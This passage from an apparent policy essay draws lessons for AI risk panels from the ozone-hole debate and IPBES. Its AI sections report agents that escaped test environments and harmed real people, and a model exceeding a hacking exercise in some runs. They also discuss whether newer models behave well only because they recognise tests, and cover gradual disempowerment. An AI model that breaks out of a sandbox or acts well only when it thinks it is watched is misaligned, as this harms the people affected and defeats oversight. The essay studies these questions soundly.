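Many chemists suspected chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. CFCs break up in the stratosphere and release chlorine, most of which soon ends up in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which do not destroy ozone. In 1986 Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed that over Antarctica these two compounds react with each other on the particles of polar stratospheric clouds, which form in the extreme cold of winter. The reaction produces chlorine gas, which the first sunlight of spring splits into single atoms. Each atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone and becomes chlorine monoxide (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂). Michael McElroy and colleagues proposed a version in which bromine also takes part.

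The chlorine has to get free again to destroy large amounts of ozone. In the cycle chemists already knew, chlorine monoxide loses its oxygen when it meets a single oxygen atom, but such atoms are scarce at the altitude of the hole. Luisa and Mario Molina worked out another route. Two molecules of chlorine monoxide join, sunlight breaks the pair apart, and both chlorine atoms are free to destroy more ozone. Because two molecules have to meet, the speed of this cycle rises with the square of their concentration, so ten times as much chlorine monoxide destroys ozone a hundred times as fast. The chemical explanation therefore depended on the concentration of chlorine monoxide, which scientists could measure.

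Ka-Kit Tung and colleagues, and separately Jerry Mahlman and Stephen Fels, thought that changes in air movement could explain the ozone hole without any unusual chemistry. Tung's group proposed that the returning sunlight warms the polar air, which rises and draws up air from below that never contained much ozone. Mahlman and Fels proposed that the atmospheric waves that normally bring ozone-rich air towards the pole had weakened.

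Linwood Callis and Murali Natarajan, of the US space agency NASA, suspected that the sun was causing the ozone loss. Solar activity had peaked around 1979. *Expedition to Antarctic*, an educational text from the Lawrence Hall of Science, explains the idea that a more active sun produces more nitrogen oxides in the upper atmosphere, which react with ozone and destroy it.

Which of the three explanations was right mattered for policy. If Solomon or McElroy was right, the hole would grow as long as CFC emissions continued. If Callis and Natarajan were right, it would close by itself as solar activity declined. Under the air-movement explanation, a ban on CFCs would not help the ozone over Antarctica, although CFCs might still thin the ozone layer elsewhere.

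### Campaigns designed to separate the explanations

In 1986 Solomon led a team of twenty investigators to McMurdo, the US base in Antarctica, to gather evidence that would help decide between the three explanations. They used instruments on the ground to take measurements through the whole depth of the atmosphere, and sent others into the ozone layer on balloons. They found unusually high levels of chlorine compounds and little nitrogen dioxide, which the solar explanation required in large amounts. That October Solomon told reporters that she suspected a chemical cause. Advocates of the air-movement explanation objected, with some reason, because a reading taken from the ground could not show precisely that the chlorine monoxide was at the same height and place as the missing ozone, and air could have moved as well.

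NASA led a larger campaign in August and September 1987, flying two aircraft from Punta Arenas in Chile. The ER-2, a high-altitude research plane, flew into the hole at the altitude where the most ozone was being lost and sampled the air. The DC-8 flew lower and used remote sensors to map ozone and particles above it. The mission plan, which NOAA's *Operational Plan* reproduces in part, contains eleven science questions. One is whether there is enough chlorine monoxide to sustain a fast cycle that does not need single oxygen atoms, the gap in the chemistry that the Molinas' route would fill. Others are how recently the air in the hole had come from the lower atmosphere, and whether the effects of chemistry and air movement can be told apart. The planners also wanted the flights to produce useful data even if every current idea turned out to be wrong.

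The table gives the main predictions and what the two campaigns found.

| Explanation | What instruments should find in the hole | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine chemistry | Much chlorine monoxide, and ozone falling after sunlight returns | Reactive chlorine at 50 to 100 times its usual level; ozone fell as sunlight returned |
| Air movements | Rising air, rich in nitrous oxide and other long-lived gases from near the ground | Little nitrous oxide, a sign that the air had sunk |
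| Solar activity | Much nitrogen dioxide, with losses starting high in the stratosphere | Little nitrogen dioxide; losses mostly between 12 and 24 km |

The best-known measurement came from the ER-2 flight of 16 September 1987. As the aircraft flew south into the hole, chlorine monoxide rose steeply and ozone fell, in what NOAA calls a "dramatic inverse correlation". On flights in late August, the instruments had already found high chlorine monoxide in the same region while ozone was still near its normal level, and the ozone disappeared over the following weeks. This sequence makes it less likely that an unusual mass of air was low in ozone and high in chlorine for unconnected reasons, which the correlation on one day could not rule out.

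Researchers used gases that hardly react to trace where the air had been. *Theoretical support for the Airborne Antarctic Ozone Experiment*, the final report of a project attached to the campaign, used these tracers to show that air transport could not have caused the 1987 ozone hole, and that little material entered the polar vortex, the ring of winds around the hole, during the flights. The tracer evidence was needed because high chlorine monoxide, which Solomon (1999) later described as one of the "fingerprints" of CFCs, supports the chemical explanation but does not rule out a contribution from air movement.

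The campaign was also hard to dismiss as one side's work. According to NASA's *Airborne Antarctic Ozone Experiment*, its partners included the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the US trade body for the industry that made CFCs.

### How the assessments worded the cause

In October 1986 NASA and four other agencies, including the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), set up the Ozone Trends Panel to check reports that ozone was declining around the world. The panel brought in more than 100 scientists, who reanalysed nearly all the ground and satellite data instead of only reviewing the literature, as an assessment normally does. Advocates of competing explanations worked together on its chapter about the Antarctic ozone hole, *Observations and Theories Related to Antarctic Ozone Changes* by Hartmann, Watson and colleagues. They included Solomon and McElroy on the chemical side, as well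 as Mahlman and Nien Dak Sze, who had worked with Tung on the air-movement explanation. Fels sat on the main panel and died before it published. The panel dedicated its report, WMO's *Report of the International Ozone Trends Panel 1988* (1988), to him as a central figure in discussions of its conclusions.

The panel released its findings in March 1988. Watson, Albritton and colleagues wrote in the *Introduction* to the report that the "weight of evidence strongly indicates" that man-made chlorine is "primarily responsible" for the ozone loss within the polar vortex. They also wrote that the unusual winter weather over Antarctica creates the isolated mass of very cold air that the chemistry needs. Together, the two statements record that the advocates of air movement were right that weather mattered but wrong about how. The report's wording was calmer than press coverage such as Physics Today's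 *Ozone Depletion at the Poles*, which reported that data that scientists presented in Colorado in May 1988 left "no doubt" about CFCs.

A year later, the first assessment under the Montreal Protocol, WMO's *Scientific Assessment of Stratospheric Ozone* (1989), kept nearly the same sentence but added bromine. It estimated that the observed reactive chlorine and bromine could explain 60 to 100% of the rapid ozone loss in September 1987, so "primarily" allowed for up to two-fifths of the loss to be unexplained. The assessment also listed among its four main findings that its own models did not adequately simulate polar clouds or polar weather.

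The previous assessment, *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, used much more tentative language. In its *Introduction and Science Summary*, Cox, Wofsy and colleagues wrote that scientists had "predicted that man-made pollutants might cause harmful effects" by changing the amount of ozone. On Antarctica, the assessment noted the large springtime decrease and left it for further analysis. It could hardly have done more, because the rival explanations appeared in print only in 1986. WMO's chronology lists no ozone assessment between 1985 and the Trends Panel, so no assessment set out the three explanations while the question was open. The mission plan, rather than the panels' reports, provides a model of how to do that.

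After an explanation failed in Antarctica, the Trends Panel still considered it for other regions. Watson and colleagues found that total ozone between 53°S and 53°N fell by 2 to 3% from 1978 to 1985, as the sun went from active to quiet. Models of that solar change predicted a fall of 0.7 to 2%, so the panel attributed a significant part of the decline to the sun. Similarly, air movement still explains why the hole is larger in some years than in others. The Ozone Secretariat (2026) attributes the size of the 2026 hole, the seventh largest since 1979, mainly to an unusually strong polar vortex. An explanation that fails for one AI incident may also be right for another, so AI panels should specify which incident they mean.

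### A treaty signed before the cause was known

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, the day of the ER-2 flight. The campaign announced its first results two weeks later, and the Trends Panel reported after six months. During the negotiations, scientists could tell delegates that the hole was real but not what caused it. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, recalled in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the delegates never discussed Antarctica. They worked from global models, in which CFCs thinned the ozone layer slowly over decades. According to Benedick, the 1985 assessment projected an average ozone loss of about 9% by the second half of the 21st century if emissions of the two main CFCs continued at the 1980 rate.

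Delegates did not have a sound measurement of worldwide ozone loss either. Some scientists had used satellite data to report that global ozone was falling by about 1% a year. The Trends Panel later rejected this figure because it was based on wrong assumptions about how part of the instruments had degraded in orbit.

Scholars have drawn opposite lessons from this. Reiner Grundmann argues in *Ozone and Climate* (2006) that ambitious policy does not require scientific consensus, and the timing of the Protocol supports him. Peter Haas emphasises in *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) a network of scientists and officials who shared an understanding of what CFCs do and brought it into their governments. On his reading, the delegates had a consensus, but a narrower one than the public debate about the hole suggests.

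Haas's reading explains more of the treaty's contents. The parties restricted CFCs and halons (fire-extinguishing gases that contain bromine), and nobody would have picked those two groups without the theory that chlorine and bromine destroy ozone. Hardly anyone in the Antarctic dispute rejected that theory. Mahlman and Fels could doubt that CFCs had caused the hole and still expect them to do damage elsewhere. But the shared theory did not determine how far to cut. The parties agreed to halve CFC consumption by the end of the century, a compromise between the United States, which had wanted much deeper cuts, and the European Community, which had wanted a weaker limit. To that extent, Grundmann is right that governments decided without scientific agreement.

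Neither reading shows how much the ozone hole influenced the delegates indirectly. They had left it off the agenda, but they had seen the pictures. Once the cause was known, the parties agreed in London in 1990 to phase out CFCs completely by 2000. They had the 1989 assessment before them, but substitutes had also become more promising, so the science was probably not the only reason.

An AI panel can separate its findings in the same way, and say which of them each response that governments are considering depends on. For example, the logs of the 2026 incidents justify stricter isolation of test environments whichever explanation of the agents' behaviour is right. The case for halting development depends on much more than those logs. The analogy with ozone is limited, because the ozone delegates agreed on a chemical reaction that laboratories had measured, while the two sides in AI research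 agree on nothing as well established about how a catastrophe would happen.

### Methyl bromide and CFC-11

Later ozone disputes were smaller, and two of them are instructive about numbers and about missing observations.

The ozone depletion potential of methyl bromide is the ozone that a given mass of it destroys, divided by the ozone that the same mass of CFC-11 destroys. When the parties first controlled methyl bromide in 1992, they used a value of 0.7. The 1994 assessment gave 0.6, the 1998 assessment 0.4 and the 2002 assessment 0.38. The estimate then rose to 0.51 in 2006 and 0.66 in 2010.

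For most of these swings, readers of the assessments can see which input had changed. The calculation multiplies several factors, including how long the gas survives in the air and how much more ozone a bromine atom destroys than a chlorine atom. Between 1994 and 1998, researchers found that soils and oceans absorb more methyl bromide than they had thought, and the estimated lifetime fell from 1.3 years to 0.7. Between 2002 and 2006, the estimate for bromine's strength relative to chlorine rose from 45 to 60. That change alone accounts for the new value, since 0.38 × 60/45 is 0.51. A government could also see that little depended on the dispute, because US law requires a phase-out of any substance with a potential of 0.2 or more, and every estimate was well above that. The parties' long argument over exemptions for farmers was about substitutes rather than this number.

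The CFC-11 case was closer to the Antarctic one, because scientists had rival explanations and looked for an observation that would distinguish between them. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11 since 2012 had been about 13,000 tonnes a year higher than in the preceding decade, a rise of about 25%. Yet countries had reported almost no production since 2006. A change in the winds could have made emissions only appear to rise, old foams and refrigerators could have been leaking faster, or someone could have been making the gas illegally.

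Montzka and colleagues found that changes in the winds could account for only part of the signal. Leakage from old products was an unlikely cause because it should change slowly and this rise was fairly sudden. Air arriving in Hawaii from eastern Asia also carried more CFC-11 than before, along with other industrial gases. They concluded that unreported production was the likely explanation, but could not locate it. A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 tonnes a year of the increase to eastern China, mostly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Global emissions fell by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019.

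The stations could locate this source because they happened to be downwind of it. Most of the world has no such station, and nobody has found where the rest of the extra CFC-11 came from. The Scientific Assessment Panel reported in its 2022 assessment that scientists had identified the source region of at least half of the unexpected emissions, but that gaps in monitoring and uncertainty about old products were too large to determine whether all of these emissions had stopped. For several other gases, it attributed some unexplained emissions to probable leaks from chemical plants and described the remainder as not understood. Readers can see how much of the problem has been explained and what kind of measurement is missing for the rest.

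According to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), the Executive Summary of the 2026 assessment is out and the full report is due at the end of the year. Atmospheric measurements and countries' reported figures still give different emissions for the greenhouse gas HFC-23. The Ozone Secretariat recounts that when the parties met in Kigali in November, they encouraged one another to share emissions data derived from observations and asked the Scientific Assessment Panel for further analysis. They also discussed new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions, which would help to explain discrepancies like this one, but they could not agree on how to run the stations and have not yet committed to paying for and hosting them.

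### The pattern applied to AI

An assessor can take a drafting pattern from these cases. The text starts from an observation that everyone accepts. It then describes each explanation as a mechanism, in words that its advocates have approved. For each one, it also states what else should be true if that explanation is right and the others are wrong. Predictions that the explanations share do not help to decide between them. For example, chemists and advocates of air movement both expected deeper holes in colder winters, so a run of cold winters with deep holes would not have favoured either explanation. Next, the text describes the observation that would distinguish the explanations and gives some indication of who could make it and when. The text should allow for several explanations being partly right, and for all of them being wrong.

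Everyone in the dispute over the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise accepts that newer models behaved better in it than Claude Mythos 5 did. They disagree about whether the newer models were trained better or recognized that they were being tested. If better training is the reason, the newer models should behave just as well when nothing in their surroundings suggests a test, but if they recognized the test, the misconduct should return in those conditions.

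A fairly small experiment could separate the extremes. Mythos 5 had gone beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, or about 21%. If disguising the test brought back misconduct at that rate, and each run was independent, the chance of 13 clean runs in a row would be under 5%. Ruling out a low rate would take far more runs. A model that misbehaved in 1% of runs on average would still have about a 5% chance of producing 300 clean runs in a row. An intermediate result, such as misconduct in one run out of twelve, would suggest that both explanations are partly right, much as weather and chlorine both contributed to the ozone hole.

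Disguising the test well enough is the hard part. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and its good behaviour then does not show how it would behave elsewhere. The test cannot simply run on the open internet, because real people were harmed last time, and a sealed copy may itself give the test away. Researchers therefore need to measure the mechanism as well as the outcome, as with the ER-2's chlorine readings. Anthropic tried this in 2025 with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. When it suppressed patterns inside the model that were associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more. The method is still crude, because suppressing those patterns may also disturb other processes in the model. But a panel could write that two explanations exist, that a disguised test with internal measurements would do much to distinguish them, and that the institute and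 the company could run it together within months. Ideally, they would agree in advance on what each result would mean.

The pattern fits gradual disempowerment less well. In this threat model, people lose influence as institutions stop needing them. The shared evidence is historical. Over the past two centuries, many states came to give ordinary people votes, schools and pensions. Kulveit and colleagues think states did this partly because they needed their people. A rival explanation is that law, organised politics and moral conviction mattered more, and that these can outlast the conditions that produced them. Someone who accepts this explanation will expect democracies to keep serving their citizens even if AI does most of the work.

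Both explanations fit the record because the countries concerned needed their people and also had institutions that protected them. Separating the explanations would require a society that had strong democratic institutions and then stopped needing most of its people, and no such society exists. States that live on oil revenue come closest, since they depend less on taxing their citizens. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was an established democracy when it discovered oil and has remained one, though an advocate of gradual disempowerment can fairly reply that Norway still needs its people to work and pay taxes.

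The first good test of this dispute would be the event itself, and by then people might have too little influence left to act on the result. If a panel wrote that "more research is needed", it would suggest to governments that they can wait for an answer. The panel would be more accurate if it set out both explanations, stated that nobody can make the deciding observation in time, and gave the partial evidence with its defects. It could also propose something to watch in the meantime, such as whether governments spend less on their citizens as they draw more of their revenue from AI companies and less from wages. Advocates of each explanation could say now how large a change would surprise them.

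## Setting out rival ways of framing the problem

IPBES, the biodiversity platform, writes for people who disagree about whether a river is above all a source of fish, a habitat or a relative. Measurements can't settle that question, as they could the question of what was destroying ozone over Antarctica. IPBES has tried to present the views side by side without choosing one. In the process, it started a public dispute among researchers about what to call the things people get from nature.

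### A framework in several vocabularies

IPBES needed a common outline so that authors working on different regions and subjects would cover the same ground. Consultations on the outline took more than two years. Díaz, Demissew and colleagues (2015) recall in *A Rosetta Stone for Nature's Benefits to People* that participants struggled to name each part of it with a single word or phrase that respected utilitarian, scientific and spiritual views. They made progress once they agreed on broad headings and let each tradition of knowledge fill them with its own categories. Governments adopted the result, the IPBES conceptual framework, in December 2013.

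The framework has six elements, which a river can illustrate. "Nature" is the water and everything that lives in it. "Nature's benefits to people" include fish and flood control. "Anthropogenic assets" are what people add, such as the boats and nets they need to get food from the fish. "Direct drivers", such as pollution or a new dam, change the river. "Institutions and governance systems and other indirect drivers", such as fishing rights and energy policy, influence the direct drivers. "Good quality of life" covers what people want in the end, including food, security, cultural identity and freedom of choice.

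The diagram of the framework has shared headings in black, scientific terms in green and terms from other knowledge systems in blue. Under "nature", "ecosystems" is in green and "Mother Earth" in blue. Under "nature's benefits to people", "ecosystem goods and services" is in green and "nature's gifts" in blue. "Mother Earth" was included largely because Bolivia contested the scientific framing, according to *Weighting the World* (Hughes and Vadrot, 2019).

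Comparing the framework to the Rosetta Stone overstates how closely its concepts match, because the stone carries one decree in three scripts. For example, a gift, unlike a service, may oblige the person who receives it to give something back. Díaz, Demissew and colleagues concede that a perfect alignment of concepts is probably unattainable, and claim only that the framework gives people enough common ground to work together.

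### Ecosystem services or nature's contributions to people

The term "ecosystem services" dates from 1981. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment of 2005 made it standard and defined the services as the benefits people get from ecosystems. It sorted them into provisioning services such as food, regulating services such as flood control, cultural services such as recreation, and supporting services such as soil formation. Defenders of the concept wanted officials to notice losses that have no market price. If a wetland cleans a town's water, for example, a finance ministry can compare the profit from draining it with the cost of a treatment plant.

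In 2017 IPBES replaced "nature's benefits to people" in its framework with "nature's contributions to people", partly because nature also harms people, for instance through disease. Díaz, Pascual and colleagues presented the new concept in *Assessing nature's contributions to people* (*Science*, January 2018). They claimed that it improved on earlier work by recognising that culture shapes every link between people and nature, and by giving indigenous and local knowledge a larger role.

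The accepted manuscript of *An inclusive approach to assess nature's contributions to people* describes two ways of applying its concept. The "generalizable" perspective is meant for comparing places and has 18 categories in three overlapping groups (regulating, material and non-material contributions). Culture is no longer a separate group, because even food has symbolic meaning as well as calories. To describe how one community sees its surroundings, assessments can use the "contextual" perspective, which has no universal categories and may group contributions around an activity such as fishing or around a sacred tree. Díaz and colleagues argued that work on ecosystem services had concentrated on economic valuation and markets, which discouraged some people from taking part and led others to oppose the whole approach. They expected the new concept to make assessments more legitimate to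 more people.

Within weeks, Leon Braat, editor-in-chief of the journal *Ecosystem Services*, explained why his journal would have rejected the article in *Five reasons why the Science publication "Assessing nature's contributions to people" …* (Braat 2018). He wrote that it ignored decades of work, and counted only four papers from his journal among the 216 references in its supplement. More than half of the journal's 650 or so papers from 2012 to 2017 addressed social aspects, and dozens dealt with culture. He argued that the new term was an old plain-language explanation of ecosystem services and that researchers already studied nature's harms as "disservices". He also saw no evidence that the new term would help findings reach policy. *Ecosystem services are inclusive and deliver multiple values* (Maes, Burkhard and Geneletti 2018) also defended the older concept.

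Braat had an interest in defending his journal, but an independent reader could check part of his case by classifying the 650 papers. The two sides would first have to agree on what to count, because a paper can survey villagers about a forest and still treat the forest as a supplier. His complaint about policy was fair at the time, since the article offered a prediction and no data.

Kenter (2018), in *IPBES*, agreed that "ecosystem services" had problems, but thought that the new term, "contributions", kept them. Both terms suggest that benefits flow one way, from nature to people, and hide what people do for nature, such as the herding and coppicing on which many species depend. Both also present nature as a means to human ends, whereas rights are ends in themselves. A company could protect a forest and claim credit for its contributions without asking whether local people wanted them.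 Kenter proposed making people's values the main heading, with ecosystem services as one item beneath it.

The article's supporters replied that they were not abolishing the older concept. Anne Larigauderie, the head of the IPBES secretariat and a co-author, had already called the new one an "evolution of and complement to" ecosystem services when the article appeared (iDiv, 2018). The laboratory of another co-author, Kai Chan, wrote that ecosystem services were an important subset of nature's contributions, but that many scholars in the social sciences and humanities hesitated to use the older term because they associated it with factories and with putting a price on nature (CHANS Lab Views' *Ecosystem services and NCP*, 2018). These replies answer the fear that IPBES would discard the older research, but not Kenter's objection, because the larger category still describes a flow from nature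 to people.

In its guide for authors, IPBES keeps both the scientific term "ecosystem goods and services" and the indigenous term "nature's gifts", grouping them under "nature's contributions to people". It also still has "Ecosystem Services" in its own name.

### The values assessment

IPBES later commissioned an assessment of how people value nature, and governments approved its summary for policymakers in July 2022. *Summary for policymakers of the methodological assessment* (Pascual, Balvanera and colleagues, 2022) sorts values into layers. Worldviews and knowledge systems shape broad values, which are life goals and moral principles such as justice. Specific values are judgements of why nature matters in a particular situation. They may be instrumental (nature as a means to an end), intrinsic (nature as an end in itself) or relational (nature as part of a meaningful relationship). Indicators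 express these values in biophysical, monetary or sociocultural terms.

The assessment also describes four "life frames", or ways people relate to nature. Three of them resemble the headings that Kenter recommended in 2018. The table shows one river under each frame, with example indicators from *Diverse values of nature for sustainability* (2023), an article in *Nature* based on the assessment.

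| Life frame | What people value in the river | Kind of value it emphasises | Possible indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living from nature | Fish to eat or sell | Instrumental | Tonnes of fish |
| Living with nature | Fish that have a right to thrive whatever people need | Intrinsic and relational | Number of fish species |
| Living in nature | A landscape that gives people a sense of place and identity | Relational | Ratings of special places |
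| Living as nature | A river that is sacred or part of the family | Kinship and oneness with nature | Stories about sacred places |

One person can hold several of these frames at once, and a government deciding about a dam needs a way to consider them together. Pascual and colleagues distinguish three situations. Values are comparable if they share a unit, as the cost of the dam and the income from its electricity do. They are compatible if officials can combine different indicators, for example by overlaying maps of fish stocks, incomes and religious sites. The loss of a sacred site is neither comparable nor compatible with new jobs, so officials should consider the two in parallel and discuss them with the people affected.

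*Diverse values of nature for sustainability* gives the example of Chilika, a lagoon in India that was on an international list of threatened wetlands from 1993 to 2001. It credits Chilika's recovery to managers who balanced fish farming and strict conservation with the fishers' ties to the lagoon, including their relationship with its dolphins. But engineers also cut a new channel to the sea in 2000, which brought back salt water, so the case doesn't show how much the broader view of values helped.

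The assessment was less neutral than its table of frames suggests. Pascual and colleagues write that no life frame is inherently better than another, but they also call for reducing the dominance of market-based instrumental values, which they link to the loss of biodiversity. These two positions are consistent if the problem is an imbalance among values. An economist who thinks that pricing nature is the best way to protect it would still conclude that IPBES had taken a side.

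The evidence of imbalance in research is fairly strong. *Diverse values of nature for sustainability* reports that 74% of the values examined in a sample of 1,163 valuation studies from 2010 to 2020 were instrumental. It also reports that fewer than 5% of published valuation studies document any use in a decision, and that economic studies do so no more often than others. This weakens the argument that monetary figures are what persuades officials, but does not refute it, because researchers often publish before anyone has made the decision.

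### What scholars of IPBES found

Jasper Montana interviewed 17 IPBES experts and administrators and observed meetings between 2013 and 2016. He found that typologies, or sorted lists of options, let people who disagreed finish a text together (Montana 2017, *Accommodating consensus and diversity in environmental knowledge production*). At one meeting on biodiversity models, a lead author suggested that someone impose a definition of "model", though probably none of the authors would like it. A colleague proposed a typology of models instead, and the final report contained several. Maud Borie and Mike Hulme had seen the same thing in the IPBES conceptual framework in 2015, calling it a way "to create a consensus out of dissensus".

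A typology still depends on who is present when it is drawn up. One expert told Montana that a few people drove the writing while others were "just there to make up numbers". A view with no advocate at the meeting may get no category, and governments that later read the list may not realise it is incomplete. Governments can also ignore every category except the one they already preferred.

Other scholars are more critical. *Enabling the IPBES conceptual framework to work across knowledge boundaries* argues that the framework forces consensus, and that its designers relied too much on words each group can interpret in its own way and neglected what the groups need to work with the framework. Borie, Mahony and colleagues (2021), in *Knowing like a global expert organization*, compared IPBES with the climate panel, the IPCC. They concluded that IPBES aims for a "view from everywhere" but, like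 the IPCC, offers a view shaped by the interests of powerful actors.

Hughes and Vadrot observed this kind of power in 2016, when governments approved IPBES's summary on pollinators. An entire chapter of the assessment used the concept of biocultural diversity, which gives authority to indigenous knowledge. After the United States objected to the term, delegates tried to remove it from the summary or confine it to a few places. Rival framings that get equal treatment in a chapter may therefore not get it in the summary that ministers read.

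These findings are compatible, because the same list can both help opponents finish a report and hide how unequal their influence was. None of these studies measures whether governments decide differently when they see several framings, and Montana suggests further research on how typologies are received.

### Three meanings of AI safety

AI experts also use "safety" to mean different things. Some mean preventing a catastrophe, others mean protecting people from harm that AI already does, and many engineers mean that a system works reliably. The choice of word can affect what an institution studies. When the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

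An AI panel could copy the format of the IPBES table and describe one system under each framing, such as an AI agent that a government wants to use to decide a million benefit claims a year.

| Question | Safety as preventing catastrophe | Safety as protection from present harms | Safety as reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would count as failure? | Officials can no longer correct or replace the agent, or an attacker uses it to get into other state systems | The agent wrongly refuses people who have little chance of appealing | The agent decides identical claims differently or fails on unusual ones |
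| What evidence is relevant? | Tests for sabotage and concealment; drills in working without the agent | Refusals and successful appeals, by group | Error rates on typical and rare claims |
| What is the usual remedy? | Limits on the agent's access; trained staff who can take over | Rights of appeal, compensation, or not using the agent | More testing; people who check difficult claims |

Such a table shows that a system may be safe in one column and unsafe in another. An agent that decides 99% of claims correctly might satisfy an engineer, but it would still make 10,000 wrong decisions a year. If most of those affected one minority, someone concerned with present harms would call the agent dangerous. Progress in one column can also cause problems in another. The more reliable the agent becomes, the more tempting it is to lay off the staff who could take over from it, which is how people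 lose influence in the gradual disempowerment model.

The distinctions from the values assessment also apply here. The agent's wrong decisions are comparable with those of human officials. Error rates and appeals are compatible, since a panel can map both by district. A wrongful refusal and a small chance of catastrophe have no common unit. An economist might multiply the chance by the number of deaths, but the UN panel has found no reliable estimate of that chance, so for now a panel can only present the two in parallel.

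The critics of IPBES would find fault with this table. It has no column for the view of Tucker and colleagues, who see the Hugging Face incident as corporate misconduct. Bender would reject the heading because she denies that "AI" names a coherent set of technologies. Kenter's advice may help with this. If the panel asked "What do people want to protect?" instead of "What is AI safety?", Bender could answer without accepting a term she rejects. The panel should also ask outside critics which columns are missing.

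### Framings that contain factual claims

Different ways of valuing a river can all be right, since it can both feed a town and be sacred to it. Framings of AI risk are harder to combine because they include predictions. Yudkowsky and colleagues expect humans to lose control of AI, with catastrophic results, unless development stops. Sinha thinks that talk of superintelligence misdirects public concern. If Yudkowsky and colleagues are right, that concern is not misdirected. A panel that presented the two as equally valid perspectives would be inviting governments to settle a factual question by preference.

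Some of these claims are testable, such as the one that warnings about extinction draw attention away from present harms. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported survey experiments with about 10,800 people, who read headlines about different AI risks. Headlines about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. The experiments do not show what happens to research budgets or parliamentary time, for which the two concerns may compete more. A panel should still report the results as evidence on a factual question rather than list the claim as part of a worldview.

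Authors can therefore separate what each framing's supporters want to protect from what they believe will happen. The values belong in the side-by-side table, and the panel can write up the predictions using the drafting pattern for rival explanations.

Experts' priorities often depend partly on what they expect to happen. Authors can test for this by asking each expert whether she would keep her framing if she accepted the other side's forecast. Someone who would still put today's benefit claimants first, even if she thought catastrophe fairly likely, disagrees about values, and the table represents her well. If she would change her priorities, her dispute is mostly about the forecast, and the panel should record it as such.

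## Labelling how sure the authors are

Governments need to know how far they can rely on each finding in an assessment. IPBES authors print a confidence term in brackets after each finding. This is a fixed phrase that describes how good the evidence is and how far it agrees. The terms are quick to read, and IPBES's *Summary for policymakers of the methodological assessment of the impact and dependence* (2026), on business and biodiversity, still defines the same four that IPBES used ten years earlier. They work fairly well when studies conflict but badly when experts hold different threat models, so an AI panel that borrows them will have to adapt them.

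### The four-box model

IPBES authors place each finding in one of four boxes, based on the quantity and quality of the evidence and on the level of agreement. IPBES describes agreement as concurrence in the data, in the literature and among experts, including experts outside the author team.

| | Limited evidence | Much evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | *Established but incomplete*: few studies, no full synthesis, or studies that address the question imprecisely | *Well established*: several independent studies that agree, or a synthesis such as a meta-analysis |
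| **Low agreement** | *Inconclusive*: little or no evidence, or only speculation | *Unresolved*: several independent studies that reach different conclusions |

Confidence is highest in the top right box and lowest in the bottom left. IPBES doesn't rank the other two against each other.

To assign a term, a chapter's authors first choose its key findings. IPBES suggests that each author then write down a judgement privately, because groups tend to converge on a view that someone has voiced and become overconfident in it. The team discusses the evidence and the level of agreement, picks a term, and explains the choice in the chapter, in what IPBES calls a traceable account. If one finding depends on another, the authors should label each separately. Review editors help keep the terms consistent across the chapter's executive summary.

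Authors must label how sure they are of each key finding in the chapter executive summaries and the summary for policymakers. Elsewhere the terms are optional, but authors may not use them casually. An author who means "likely" in the everyday sense has to write "probably" instead.

IPBES also advises authors to avoid "unresolved" and "established but incomplete" where possible, by rewording findings to focus on what is known. This helps ministers with little time to read. But an AI panel following this advice could report that agents escaped their test environments, label that "well established", and leave out whether such agents could cause a catastrophe. IPBES separately warns authors not to drop improbable, high-consequence events for the sake of consensus, and an AI panel would need to give that warning priority.

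### The likelihood scale

Confidence terms do not stand for probabilities. For those, IPBES has a separate scale of likelihood terms.

| Likelihood term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | Over 99% |
| Very likely | Over 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% |
| About as likely as not | 33 to 66% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | Under 1% |

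The IPBES guide's chart of the scale prints "more than" signs beside the three "unlikely" terms, but the text makes clear that they should be "less than" signs. The ranges overlap on purpose, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". Authors start from "about as likely as not" and move towards either end of the scale only as far as the evidence allows.

Authors may use a likelihood term only for a well-defined outcome, and only when they have probabilistic information, such as statistics or model results, to combine with their own judgement. They normally add it to a finding already rated "well established". If they have a robust estimate, IPBES prefers that they print the range itself, such as 90 to 95%. They may not write "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. "Virtually certain" is easy to misread because it also appears in the four-box model as an optional term for the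 very strongest findings, where it does not mean a probability over 99%.

Under these rules, an AI panel could not attach a likelihood term to human extinction, because the UN panel has found no reliable estimate to base it on. The term would also convey very little, because the concerned group and the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, who put the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 20% and 0.12%, could both agree that it is "unlikely".

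### The climate panel's scheme

IPBES adapted its four boxes from a scheme that Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider proposed in 2000 to authors at the IPCC, the climate panel. The IPCC has since moved to a finer scheme. Its authors rate evidence as limited, medium or robust and agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. They also use a likelihood scale, with the IPBES ranges and a few extra ones. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book about the IPCC, counts two sets of terms in this scheme, while Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* counts three and reports criticism that the distinctions between them are unclear. A more serious drawback for a panel whose experts disagree is that "medium confidence" can mean either a few studies that agree or many that don't, two situations that IPBES labels separately. The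 IPCC does have one rule worth copying, that authors should present low-confidence findings only on matters of major concern and should explain why they are doing so.

### One million species

In May 2019 IPBES announced that around one million animal and plant species were threatened with extinction. The figure spread worldwide before the chapter behind it was public. Andy Purvis, one of the assessment's authors, had worked on the calculation and explained it in *A million threatened species?*

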